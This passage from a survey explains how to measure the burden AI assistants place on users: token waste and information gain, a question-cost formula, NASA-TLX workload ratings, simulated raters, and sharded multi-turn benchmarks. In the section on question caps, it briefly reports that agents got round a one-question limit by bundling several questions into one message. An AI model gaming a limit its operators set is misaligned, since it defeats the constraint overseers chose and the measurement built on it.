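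Output counts may also include text that the user never sees, such as the model's reasoning or its instructions to other software. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) classed roughly 18% of agents' output tokens as waste. Failure did not fully explain this waste, since successful runs were more wasteful than failed ones in the reasoning of one model, Kimi K3. Hidden waste costs money but burdens the user only by making them wait longer. The count of tokens read should include only text that appeared on the screen, and even that count is an upper limit because people skim.

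### Information gain and token waste

A reply that repeats the previous one adds as many tokens as a reply that solves the problem. Gorle, Yadav and Weissman (2025), in *Quantifying Information Gain and Redundancy in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, propose two measures that take the content into account:

- Information gain per turn is the amount of new information, in bits, that a reply contributes.
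- The token waste ratio is the fraction of a reply that is redundant given the conversation so far.

If 100 of the 250 tokens in the last train reply repeat booking conditions from an earlier one, its token waste ratio is 0.4.

One bit of information halves the number of equally likely possibilities. The gain from a turn is the user's uncertainty before it minus the uncertainty after it. Suppose the user knows that eight trains run on Friday and that exactly one meets both conditions, so identifying it takes three bits. The first reply rules out one train, a gain of log₂(8/7), or 0.19 bits. The second rules out another, a gain of log₂(7/6), or 0.22 bits. The question about the budget gives the user no information. The last reply identifies the right train among the remaining six, a gain of log₂(6), or 2.58 bits.

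The total information gain is three bits, the same as the successful version delivers in one reply, so the evaluator has to divide effort by gain to tell the two conversations apart. The user's effort is about 52 weighted tokens per bit in the successful version and 153 in the other.

The same subtraction works for the assistant's uncertainty about what the user wants. *Ask to Be Sure* (2026) uses it to score an assistant's turn by how much that turn, together with the user's answer, narrows down a recommendation. By that measure, asking about a budget the user hasn't stated can be valuable even though the question gives the user no information. Asking for a budget the user has already given should give neither the user nor the assistant new information.

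Real conversations seldom come with a list of possible answers. He, Kasiviswanathan and Janzing (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain*, estimate the gain from the text instead. Their method splits each reply into sentences and turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Sentences close in meaning to the user's question get more weight. Each sentence then reduces the uncertainty in the direction of its meaning, and a second sentence with the same meaning reduces it by less. The gain from a turn is

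gain = ½ × log(det Σ before / det Σ after)

where Σ is a matrix describing the remaining uncertainty and det Σ, its determinant, reflects how large that uncertainty is. On two sets of human preferences between replies, the score agreed with people's choices 84% of the time (MT-Bench) and 66% of the time (Chatbot Arena).

The score measures how much new and relevant material a reply contains, whether or not it is true. The offer of the 14:10 train would score well because it is new and about trains to Paris. Adding a sentence can never lower the score, so an assistant can pad its replies with relevant detail at no penalty. The score also comes from the transcript alone, so it can't reflect what the user already knew. It measures what the assistant delivered, and estimating burden also requires a token count.

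Several studies suggest that replies become less informative as conversations go on. In tests on four older models, Gorle and colleagues found that the gain per turn fell when the user added nothing new. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) measured how much of what models offered was redundant, using a checklist that credits each useful item only once. Redundancy rose from 44.2% at turn 4 to 59.2% at turn 12 when users gave no new information about their intentions, and from 36.2% to 77.4% when users clarified their intentions. The method partly explains the steeper rise, because once the model has covered most of the checklist, nearly everything it adds counts as redundant.

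*KnowMT-Bench* (2025) compared single-turn answers with answers given at the end of a longer dialogue. Twelve of the 13 models used more tokens per correct fact in the longer dialogues. A user late in a conversation may therefore have to read more to learn the same amount.

Some redundancy is useful. After ten turns of changes to an itinerary, a full summary contains almost nothing new, but it saves the user from scrolling back to piece the plan together. A high token waste ratio is therefore a reason to read the replies, but it doesn't prove that they were bad.

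### User-attention cost

Short, needless questions barely register in a token count. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, propose a user-attention cost that deals with them directly. For each optional question that an assistant asks, the cost is

1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

The 1 is a fixed penalty for interrupting the user. The first bracket is a penalty for reading effort, where r is the question's readability from 0 to 20. The second is a penalty for avoidable questions, where v is the question's value from 0 to 10. An LLM judge assigns both scores. A question gets a high value only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the assistant can't look it up, the task requires it and the user can supply it. A conversation's total penalty is the sum over all its optional questions.

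A question with a readability of 16 and a value of 8 counts as 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units. The assistant's question about the budget in the train conversation is perfectly clear but has no value, so it would count as 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 units. If the user had never mentioned a budget, the same question might count as little more than 1. The formula covers only questions, so it leaves out the two wrong trains and can supplement the weighted token cost but not replace it.

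Lost context seems to cause many avoidable questions. In one of the paper's follow-up tests, GPT-6 Astra handled telecom support, and 49 of 59 redundant requests were for a number the user had already given. The rate of repeated questions about the phone line fell from 36% without lasting memory to 1% when the system kept a word-for-word record of the user's answers.

#### Does the cost match what people find tiring?

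Zhang and colleagues had two annotators compare 120 pairs of conversations without seeing the cost scores. In 60 of the pairs, both conversations had the same number of questions and similar lengths. For these pairs, the annotators picked the conversation with the higher user-attention cost as the more tiring one in 75% of their answers, excluding ties (95% interval 64.5% to 84.9%). This agreement is clearly better than chance but not strong.

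In the other 60 pairs, one conversation had more questions than the other. Annotators found that conversation's questions more burdensome in 90.8% of answers, but found the conversation more tiring overall in only 62.5%, so evidently other things besides questions tire people too.

Most of the 75% agreement comes from the penalty for avoidable questions. The value score alone matched the annotators' overall judgement in 73.6% of answers, while reading effort alone matched it in 57.3%, which could be chance. The pairs differed little in reading effort, so this was a weak test of it. The researchers also chose only pairs whose estimated burden differed by at least half a unit, which makes agreement easier. The annotators were reading transcripts of simulated users, and someone who had to answer the questions might judge them differently.

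#### What limits on questions save

The researchers then capped the number of optional questions. Eight models acted as agents in retail, airline, telecom and online shopping tasks, with a simulated user who gave details only when the agent asked for them. Without a cap, the agents asked 2.84 optional questions per session and scored 49.4 out of 100 on task reward, the benchmarks' own measure of whether the task got done.

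| Limit on questions | User-attention cost saved | Saved if required exchanges also count | Task reward lost | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 37.7% | 7.1 points | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 26.5% | 4.0 points | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 17.3% | 2.8 points | 80% |

The savings shrink by about half in the third column because the standard formula exempts exchanges that company policy requires, such as identity checks, which outnumbered the optional questions. A customer who has to confirm an address is unlikely to care whether policy required the question, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to total burden.

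The loss of reward is also larger than it looks. Agents that could not ask questions still earned about 35 points, so asking added only 14 points, and limiting them to one question removed half of that gain. In online shopping, one question preserved 93% of the benefit, since the agent could ask about size, colour and price in the same message. In the other three areas, it preserved 20% to 35%.

Agents can also get around the limit by putting several questions in one message. With a cap of one, agents averaged 0.84 messages with optional questions per session, but those messages contained an average of 1.74 separate questions per session. Counting messages would miss about half of what the user had to answer.

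The model that asked more questions gained less from asking. On telecom tasks without a cap, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 optional questions per session and scored 5.5 points higher than when it didn't ask, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher. Astra's sessions also contained nearly 12 exempt exchanges each, so the question count understates how busy its users were.

### Turn counts need an outcome

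None of these counts shows whether the user achieved their goal. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) collected this information with a browser extension that let people submit a ChatGPT conversation with its purpose, a note on how it went and a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5. In a two-week pilot, 25 college students contributed 194 usable conversations. The researchers counted a conversation as failed only when the student's note or rating showed that the goal was not met.

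Failed conversations averaged 6.11 user turns and successful ones 3.12. A few very long conversations raised both averages, but the medians, 4 and 2, have nearly the same ratio. Of the conversations with at least one follow-up message, 30.0% failed, compared with 12.0% of those with a single user turn.

The paper treats extended interaction as a sign of difficulty, but 70% of conversations with follow-ups succeeded, and task type may explain part of the difference. Coding conversations averaged 5.32 turns and failed 32.0% of the time, while planning conversations averaged 2.81 turns and failed 11.5% of the time.

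The 12.0% of single-turn conversations that failed would appear from the log to have taken the least effort. Users also stop adding to the count when they give up, as one student did in a long coding session because it was "too much work to continue troubleshooting".

Satisfaction ratings are a poor measure of whether a conversation succeeded. The average rating was 4.19 out of 5, yet 23.1% of the conversations failed. One student sent 16 follow-up messages, rated the conversation 4, and noted that the answers were wrong about 10% of the time. Failed conversations got lower ratings on average, 3.02 against 4.54 for the others, but part of that gap exists because a low rating was one of the criteria for failure.

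The students chose which conversations to submit. The researchers asked for ones that seemed worth reflecting on, good or bad, and encouraged at least one a day. The 23.1% is therefore a failure rate among conversations that students found notable, and the rate across all their use could be higher or lower. Ojewale and colleagues suggest also collecting a random sample of conversations automatically and comparing the two failure rates. An evaluator with access only to logs could do something similar by asking a random sample of users, at the end of a conversation, whether they got what they needed.

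## Asking users about their workload

A log records how much a user wrote and read, but not how hard the conversation felt. Two people can send the same four messages, one without much thought and the other with growing irritation, and the only way to learn of the difference is to ask them. Workload is the demand a task places on a person, as that person reports it. Researchers most often measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire with six rating scales that began in aviation research. *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 10% of the papers at CHI 2024, a large conference on human-computer interaction, used it.

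### The six scales

The NASA-TLX questionnaire dates from 1988. Hart and Staveland's *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* reports on 16 experiments with tasks that ranged from simple mental exercises to flying a simulated aircraft. It defines workload as the burden on a person of reaching a particular level of performance, so the same request to an assistant can be light work for one user and heavy work for another.

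Hart and Staveland began with a longer list of scales. They dropped fatigue because people seemed to regard it as separate from workload, and stress because it overlapped with almost everything else. The score may therefore not reflect how worn out a user is after an hour with an assistant.

People rate what the task demanded on three of the remaining scales, and how they got on with it on the other three. Each scale is a line divided into 20 equal intervals and scored from 0 to 100. The table shows invented answers for the user in the train conversation. The weights reflect how much each scale contributed to that user's workload.

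| Scale | What it covers in a typed conversation | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Deciding what to ask, remembering details, checking replies | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Physical demand | Typing, scrolling and clicking | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | Feeling rushed | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Performance | How well the user thinks they did (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 45 | 2 | 90 |
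| Effort | How hard the user had to work for that result | 65 | 3 | 195 |
| Frustration | Feeling insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed or annoyed | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| Total | | 305 | 15 | 965 |

The mental demand, effort and frustration scales suit a chat well, but the other three fit badly. The frustration scale combines five feelings into one rating, whereas separate emotion scales can tell them apart.

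Physical demand will be close to zero for most people at a keyboard. It matters more for someone typing on a phone or with an injured hand.

Users rate temporal demand by how leisurely or frantic the pace was, but in a chat they largely set the pace themselves. Someone who waits two minutes for every reply could truthfully call the pace slow and get a low score, even though waiting is part of the burden. Time pressure is more likely to come from outside the conversation, for instance because cheap tickets are selling out.

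On the Performance scale, users rate how successful they were, but the assistant did part of the work, so some people will rate the assistant instead. Users also can't report a failure they haven't noticed. Someone who books the wrong train without realizing it will give a good rating. The scale also runs from good on the left to poor on the right, and NASA acknowledges in its manual that this has confused people. A user who means 10 but marks 90 adds 13 points to their unweighted score.

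### Weighted and raw scores

To set the weights, the user compares the scales two at a time and picks the one that contributed more to the task's workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the user picked it, from 0 to 5. Six scales make 15 pairs, so the weights always add up to 15. The train user picked frustration in four of the five pairs that included it and never picked physical demand.

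weighted score = sum of (rating × weight) / 15 = 965 / 15 = 64.3

raw score = sum of ratings / 6 = 305 / 6 = 50.8

The weighted score is higher mainly because it gives no weight to physical demand, which was rated very low, and more than half the weight to mental demand and frustration. Some researchers report the sum of the ratings, here 305 out of 600, so readers need to check which score a study used.

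Deleting the physical demand scale, which might seem sensible for a chat, would raise the raw score from 50.8 to 60 even though the user's experience was the same. In *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, Hart (2006) found 12 articles that deleted scales and six that added some. Hart accepts such changes if researchers test the new version first, but objects to calling it NASA-TLX when it has little in common with the original.

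The sources disagree about when to collect the weights. Hart describes asking people at the start of a study what workload means to them. Hart and Staveland had found that such general weights reduced differences between people but made the score barely more sensitive to changes in the task. They proposed task-specific weights instead, and NASA tells researchers to collect these after people have some experience of the task. This procedure is better for assistants because people can't judge what made a conversation demanding before they have had it.

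*Weight watchers*, by Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues (2021), deals with problems in the pairwise method. Some of the method's limits follow from arithmetic. No scale can receive more than a third of the total weight, even if frustration is all that matters to the user. The six scales can't receive equal weights either, because the total of 15 doesn't divide evenly by six. A user with a strict order of importance would produce the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The ties in the train example mean that some of the user's choices went in a circle, such as choosing frustration over effort, effort over mental demand, and mental demand over frustration.

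*Investigating the Task Load* (2025) notes that many researchers skip the weights to save time. Hart looked at 29 studies that compared raw scores with weighted ones. The raw score was more sensitive in some, less in others and equally sensitive in the rest, so Hart told readers to "take your pick". For conversations with an assistant, the raw score is the better default because users don't have to make the 15 choices that set the weights. Reporting all six ratings alongside it lets readers see which ones account for a difference in scores.

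### Criticisms and replies

Ratings on the six scales tend to rise and fall together, so they may not all be needed. *Investigating the Task Load* cites earlier work by Hendy and colleagues suggesting that a single rating might be enough. Hart replies that the scales overlap because they all measure some aspect of the same thing, but that explanation rather supports using a single rating.

Hart and Staveland's separate workload scales are better than a single overall rating. Overall ratings differed widely between people, with a standard deviation often as much as half the average. They also seemed to reflect time pressure in one task and effort in another. Separate scales help show what went wrong. High frustration with low mental demand might point to needless repetition, while the reverse might point to replies that are hard to check.

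The questionnaire also mixes the demands of a task with the person's response and the result. Hart and Staveland argue that this is justified because people adapt to heavy demands by dropping parts of the task or lowering their standards. A user who faces very long replies may stop checking them, which reduces their effort even though the replies are as demanding as before. Researchers can see this in the separate ratings but not in the overall score.

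A score has no absolute meaning. In 2006, Hart saw no prospect of a useful "redline", a point above which workload is too high, so the train user's 64.3 can't show that the conversation was too much work. Hart and Staveland also doubted that scores from different types of task were comparable, but found that people ranked tasks in much the same order even when their scores differed. It therefore makes sense to have the same people use both assistants on equivalent tasks and compare the scores.

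People also judge a task against what they did just before, so a mediocre conversation will feel easy after a disastrous one. They spread their ratings to fit the range of tasks in the study, too. Hart recommends giving people examples to anchor their ratings and controlling what they experience beforehand. In a comparison of two assistants, half the participants should start with each.

The questionnaire's development falls short of some current standards. HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of rating scales, gives it 38% on a checklist of good practice. It meets the guidelines on defining workload and explaining where the items came from, but not the one that calls for ten participants per initial item. Hart, who helped create the questionnaire, reviewed 550 studies and concluded that it reliably detects important changes in a task. However,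 Hart did not choose the studies at random.

### The User Burden Scale

With NASA-TLX, people rate the workload of a task they have just done. The User Burden Scale, by Suh and colleagues, covers a whole computing system, including its financial and privacy burdens. Suh (2019), in *Supporting Long-Term Health Monitoring by Reducing User Burden and Enhancing User Benefit*, explains that people have to rate burden themselves because the same expense can burden them differently. For example, a $300 phone with a $40 monthly fee is a small expense for a wealthy person but a heavy burden for a poor one.

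Suh and colleagues reviewed earlier research, interviewed users, and ran a statistical analysis of 26 candidate items to choose the scale's final items. They then found that the scale distinguished systems people had abandoned from systems they still used. This check is useful because it connects people's answers to something they did. It doesn't prove that burden made them leave, since people may remember a product they gave up on as worse than it was.

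NASA-TLX is the better choice for the train conversation. The User Burden Scale is better for questions such as whether an assistant has been worth the trouble over a month. A month-long study could use both, giving users NASA-TLX after a sample of conversations and the User Burden Scale at the end.

### Why one rating at the end is not a running total

A user's rating after 20 turns won't reflect the work of all 20. Hart and Staveland explain that people can directly report only what is still in short-term memory and have to reconstruct the rest, because each moment's experience displaces the one before.

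According to the peak-end rule in psychology, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. Duration neglect is the related finding that the length of an experience has little effect on how people judge it.

The best-known experiment is reported in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, by Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993). In one trial, 32 men held a hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same with the other hand, but kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When the researchers asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, which involved more pain in total but ended less painfully.

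Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments*, found the same pattern in patients who rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. The procedures lasted from a few minutes to more than an hour. Patients' later ratings of the total pain closely matched how much it hurt at the worst moment and in the last few minutes, and had little to do with the procedure's length. In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) showed people pleasant and unpleasant films of different lengths, and length again made little difference to how people rated them afterwards.

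Suppose a user rates workload on a single scale after each of five replies and gives 20, 30, 60, 80 and 80. The ratings add up to 270, and the average of the peak and the end is 80. Now suppose the conversation continues for three more replies, which the user rates 60, 40 and 20. The sum rises to 390, but the average of the peak and the end falls to 50. If the user's final judgement follows the peak-end rule, they will rate the longer conversation as less work, even though it contains the whole shorter one plus three more replies.

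Users may therefore rate an assistant too leniently in a final questionnaire if it struggles for most of the conversation but finishes smoothly. The train conversation ends with the right train, so the user's rating might understate the earlier trouble.

The peak-end rule comes from studies of pain and films, not chats. A chat user also has a goal, and may feel relieved at achieving it, which is a fair reason to give a better rating. The average of the peak and the end is a simplified model of memory, so evaluators shouldn't use it to correct people's scores.

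Adding up a user's workload ratings gives only a rough total. Hart and Staveland caution that the ratings don't form a ratio scale, so 80 isn't necessarily twice as much workload as 40. They also weren't sure that equal distances on the rating line meant equal differences in workload. A graph of the ratings over the conversation is more informative than their total.

### Ratings during the conversation

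Asking during the conversation relies less on memory and leaves some record of users who quit before a final questionnaire. NASA allows researchers to collect ratings during a task, after each part of it, or at the end.

Asking users about their workload adds to the burden being measured. If each rating takes five seconds, completing all six scales after each of the four replies in the train conversation would take two minutes, half as long as the conversation. A single question after each reply would take 20 seconds in total. It is usually better to ask one question repeatedly, such as "How demanding was that last exchange?", and save the full questionnaire for the end.

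The best time to ask users about their workload is after they have read a reply and before they start writing. In *Multitasking with Alexa*, Edwards, Liu and colleagues (2019) interrupted 24 students who were copying or rewording a text and had them ask a smart speaker a question. Afterwards, the students took an average of 3.6 seconds to resume copying and 5.6 seconds to resume rewording. A rating prompt on a screen is a different sort of interruption, but it too will probably be more disruptive if it appears while the user is composing a message.

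How often to ask depends on what the evaluator needs to know. In the eight-reply example, asking after every third reply would produce two ratings of 60 and miss the peak of 80. Asking after every second reply, starting with the first, would produce 20, 60, 80 and 40. Their average is 50, close to the 48.75 from all eight ratings, but their sum is 200 instead of 390. Sums are therefore comparable only when users of both assistants are asked on the same schedule, and even then a longer conversation will produce more ratings, which raise the total.

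For long conversations, asking users to rate their workload after every second or third reply is a reasonable compromise, as is asking after each part of the task if the parts are clear. The questions shouldn't appear only after an obvious failure, because the ratings would then cover only the bad moments. Frequent questions may make users notice irritation they would otherwise have ignored. To check for this, an evaluator can question a random group of users only at the end and compare their turn counts and final ratings with everyone else's.

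Researchers can also wait until the conversation is over and ask the user to rate their workload while reviewing it. NASA describes two simulation studies, one of them with helicopters, in which people rated their workload while watching a replay. These ratings correlated highly with ones collected during the task. A chat transcript is an easy replay to provide, and reviewing it afterward doesn't interrupt the conversation. However, the review still takes the user's time, and they already know how the conversation turned out. The transcript also doesn't show the pauses and half-written messages that a video would.

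### What studies with chatbots have found

In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), Pilli and Nallur tested whether people report more workload after a harder conversation. They had 1,648 people talk to a chatbot and then make a decision, such as how to split a budget. Half had a simple dialogue with yes-or-no questions, such as whether they liked pop music. For the other half, the chatbot described four options in terms of one another. For example, the second artist performed twice as many shows as the first, and the third earned half as much as the first. This group had to compare the options and remember the last one.

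The researchers ran two studies with different decisions. The effects below are given as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Scale | First study (548 people) | Second study (1,100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 0.85 | 1.08 |
| Effort | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Physical demand | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.26 |

If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.85 means that about 80% of people in the complex group reported more mental demand than the average person in the simple group. Frustration, perceived performance and time pressure also got worse, but by less.

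The questionnaire therefore detects a large difference in mental demand between conversations. But the complex dialogue was designed to be hard, with arithmetic and a memory test, so the study doesn't show how well the scales measure the milder strain of correcting an assistant or reading padded replies. People rated their workload after rereading their transcript, which may have helped them remember.

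Self-reports and behaviour agreed only loosely. In the second study, participants with the complex dialogue took almost twice as long over each response (27.6 seconds against 15.0), but individuals' response times and self-reported mental demand had a correlation of only 0.16. Logged response times are therefore a poor substitute for asking the user.

For *Cognitive Load and Productivity Implications in Human-Chatbot Interaction*, Schmidhuber, Schlögl and Ploder (2021) asked 22 people to answer 13 questions using an unfamiliar business program. Half could also use a chatbot that searched the program for them. The chatbot group had an average weighted workload score of 21.6, against 28.6 for the others, and answered 86.2% of the questions correctly, against 63.8%. But they took four minutes longer on average.

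The study is too small to support firm conclusions. If scores varied as widely as Hart and Staveland found, a gap of seven points between two groups of 11 could easily be chance. The paper describes the software group's workload as 32% higher, but such a percentage is meaningful only on a ratio scale. It also reports higher performance ratings for the chatbot group, which got more answers right. On the original scale, higher ratings mean worse performance, so this group would have thought it did worse, unless the researchers had reversed the scale.

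Chatbot users rated the work as more than three times as physically demanding as the other group did, which Schmidhuber and colleagues attribute to typing. Both groups gave physical demand very little weight, so it hardly affected their overall scores. The difference is still a reason to keep the physical demand scale when one system involves much more typing than the other.

Some workload scores in studies of assistants measure the user's task rather than the assistant. For example, Edwards and colleagues report average scores of 50.2 for rewording a text and 43.6 for copying one. These scores compare two writing tasks, and some of the rated trials involved no request to the smart speaker.

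### Predicting workload with simulated users

Recruiting people to fill in questionnaires is slow and expensive. *Synthetic TLX* tests whether a language model that simulates a user can predict the ratings people would give. Kuo and colleagues had 162 people write emails, shop on a website, or solve a mystery by asking a chatbot for files. Each person did three versions of one type of task and filled in the unweighted questionnaire after each version.

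One version was a baseline, a second made the task more complex, and a third made it needlessly awkward. In the chatbot task, the complex version changed its style, inserted advertisements and kept changing the codes for the files. The awkward version restated every request, summarised each file after showing it, and repeatedly invited the user to take the next step.

Gemini 3.1 Pro then predicted the ratings under four sets of instructions. Its predictions were best when it was told to imagine it was a human and carried out the task before rating it. The table gives the totals for the chatbot task, out of 600.

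| Version of the chatbot | People | Best simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 276.5 | 102.2 |
| Complex | 344.9 | 137.9 |
| Awkward | 314.4 | 133.2 |

The awkward chatbot's worst fault was repeating itself, as many assistants do, yet it raised the total of the human ratings by 38 points, or about six points per scale. This is evidence that padding makes a conversation feel like more work, and it is more direct than a token count.

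The simulation's average ratings in the chatbot task correlated strongly with people's, at 0.834, where 1 is a perfect correlation. But that figure covers all six scales at once, so some of the agreement may come from easy guesses, such as that a chat is more mentally than physically demanding. A correlation also doesn't show whether the ratings were similar in overall level, and the simulated totals were less than half of the human ones.

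Kuo and colleagues corrected the level of the simulated ratings by fitting a straight line between them and the human ratings. This reduced the error, but they measured the reduction on the same data they used to fit the line, so it would probably be smaller on a new task. The correction also requires some human ratings.

The simulation was least reliable at comparing two altered versions, which is similar to an evaluator's comparison of two assistants. People found the complex chatbot clearly more demanding than the awkward one, by 30.5 points, but the simulated gap was under five points and could have been due to chance. On the website, people found the awkward version harder (200.7 against 158.4), but in the simulation, the complex one scored as harder (184.7 against 150.3). Fitting a line can't correct this because it doesn't change the order of the predictions. The order was also reversed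 in the email task, though people's ratings there differed too little to be sure which version they found harder. Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.5 also reversed the order when the researchers repeated the email task with them.

Simulated users' ratings also vary much less than people's. In the baseline email task, with 54 ratings from each group, the standard error was 19.1 points for people and 1.4 for the simulation. An evaluator who used the spread of the simulated ratings to plan a study would recruit far too few participants.

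Kuo and colleagues recommend using simulation to improve a design before testing it with people, not instead of testing it. Simulation correctly predicted that both altered versions would be more demanding than the baseline in all three tasks. A developer could therefore use it to check whether a change to an assistant has made a task noticeably harder, and then ask real users how much harder it feels.

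## Testing whether failures compound over turns

Harder tasks tend to take more turns, so logs and questionnaires can show that a long conversation was hard work but not whether its length made the assistant worse. To test this more fairly, researchers can give an assistant the same task twice, once in a single message and once spread over several, and compare the results.

### How a sharded simulation works

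Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, developed a test of this kind that later studies have adapted. A sharded simulation splits a complete request into pieces, or shards, and reveals at most one of them per user turn. One of the requests is a school maths problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, although 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. The researchers split the problem into five shards:

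1. How long will it take before Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is with Jay's sister.
3. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. Jay wants 60 in total.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

The language model GPT-4o-mini simulates the user and sends the first shard in its own words. The assistant is not told that more information is coming. After it replies, a classifier sorts the reply into one of seven types, such as a clarifying question, a refusal or an attempt at an answer. If the reply is an attempt, the software extracts the answer and checks it, and a correct answer ends the conversation. Otherwise, the simulated user picks the shard that best fits the assistant's reply, and the cycle repeats until no shards are left.

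An assistant that answers after the first four shards will probably give three hours, which is correct based on those shards. The fifth shard changes the correct answer to five hours, and the test shows whether the assistant can revise its earlier answer.

Comparing five versions of the conversation helps explain a drop in scores. The table gives the average scores of two models on tasks involving code, database queries, commands to software tools, and maths. The last condition is named after a rolling snowball and is unrelated to Jay's.

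| Condition | What the user sends | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The original request in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Concatenated | All the shards in one message, as a list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Sharded | One shard per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Recap | One shard per message, then a final message repeating them all | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Snowball | One new shard per message, along with all the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |

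The concatenated condition checks whether the splitting and rewording lost any information. These models scored only about two points lower in it, so most of the sharded loss comes from spreading the request over several messages. The recap condition ends with the same information as the concatenated one, yet its scores are 14 to 18 points lower. The only difference is the preceding conversation, so the earlier messages must still hurt performance after the recap.

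The stopping rule favors the assistant in the sharded condition, where it can attempt an answer after every message and needs only one to be right. In the full condition, it gets a single attempt. The simulation seems to have worked well. Of several hundred conversations that Laban and Hayashi checked by hand, fewer than 5% contained an error by the simulator, the classifier or the answer extractor, and fewer than 2% contained one that disadvantaged the assistant.

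### Aptitude and unreliability

A language model can reply differently each time it receives the same message, so the researchers ran every task ten times in each condition. Each run got a score from 0 to 100. Besides the average, they calculated two figures for each task:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude is a model's estimated score in its good runs, and unreliability is the gap between that score and its score in bad runs. If a model's summaries of the same documents score about 80 in good runs and 30 in bad ones, its aptitude is about 80 and its unreliability is about 50.

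These measures are much cruder for tasks graded only as right or wrong, where every run scores 0 or 100. Under the usual percentile calculation, a model that solves such a task in two to eight runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. A fall from ten successes to three would therefore leave aptitude unchanged and appear entirely as unreliability. Four of the study's six task types are graded this way. High aptitude on them means that the model can solve the task at least occasionally, so a user who asks once may still get a wrong answer.

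### The fall from 90% to 65%

The main experiment covered 15 models, 600 tasks and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. In their introduction, Laban and Hayashi report that average performance fell from 90% with the full request to 65% with the sharded one. Their detailed results imply a larger fall. The average relative loss across the six task types was 39%. On the four types with right and wrong answers, scores averaged about 84% with the full request and 49% with the sharded one.

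Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. For the same sharded task, a model's best and worst runs differed by about 50 points. Strong models declined about as much as weak ones, and the two reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, did no better than the rest.

The researchers propose four causes:

- Models attempt a full answer too early and fill the gaps with assumptions.
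- They rely too heavily on their earlier wrong attempts, and their answers become bloated as they patch them.
- They give too much weight to the first and last messages and neglect the ones in between.
- They write long replies, which introduce more assumptions and draw attention away from what the user said.

The causes overlap, since a model that answers early also has more of its own text to rely on later. The reasoning models' replies were 33% longer than the others', which might explain why the extra reasoning didn't help.

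Researchers disagree about how far the result applies to real conversations. Laban and Hayashi argue that their test underestimates the problem, because the simulated user always supplies everything the assistant needs and never wanders off the subject, but they acknowledge that splitting a request as finely as possible may be unrealistic. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, object that real users also change topic and ask follow-up questions that stand on their own. In their sample of real chats, 36.4% of the later user turns did not depend on anything earlier in the conversation.

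The size of the drop also depends on the type of task. When Laban and Hayashi had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate a document that arrived two sentences at a time, scores didn't fall, because new sentences didn't require changes to the earlier translation. The large drop occurs in requests where a later detail can change the whole answer.

### When the user changes their mind

A sharded user only adds information. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested users who also correct themselves and move on to related tasks. The researchers took an existing problem with a known answer and invented earlier messages leading up to it. For example, a user who finally wants a restaurant in Brooklyn might first ask for one in New York. The last message completes the original problem, so the original answer key still applies.

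In the main test, the user revealed a detail twice, revised a detail twice and switched tasks twice, for up to seven user turns. The table shows the percentage of problems that GPT 5.5 solved.

| Task | One message | After six changes |
|---|---|---|
| School maths (200 problems) | 99.0 | 80.5 |
| Database queries (100) | 80.0 | 71.0 |
| Web research (100) | 65.0 | 57.0 |
| Software repair (50) | 86.0 | 80.0 |

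The software result is 40 problems solved instead of 43, a difference that could easily be chance. Three other models, GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3, fell to zero on these tasks. A limit of 100 tool calls per user turn was a major cause, at least for GPT 5.1, which used most of its calls searching through files and ran out before finishing. Scores like these are weak evidence of whether a model understood what the user wanted.

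Switching tasks lowered maths scores the most. GPT 5.5 scored 96.0% when the user only revealed details late, 97.0% when the user only revised them, and 87.5% when the user only switched tasks. When Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 to state what the user currently wanted, it was right 96% of the time after two revisions but only 82% after two switches. So in some conversations, the model had misidentified the request before it started on the answer.

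*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a smaller event, in which a user suggests a change and then accepts or rejects it. Its benchmark, Intent-Eval, adapts 414 of Laban and Hayashi's tasks. In one, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound, and the assistant has to work out the total cost, which is $300. Partway through, the user may ask two neutral questions about the number of bags, or suggest two bags instead of four. The answer becomes $150 if the user accepts the suggestion and stays $300 if the user rejects it.

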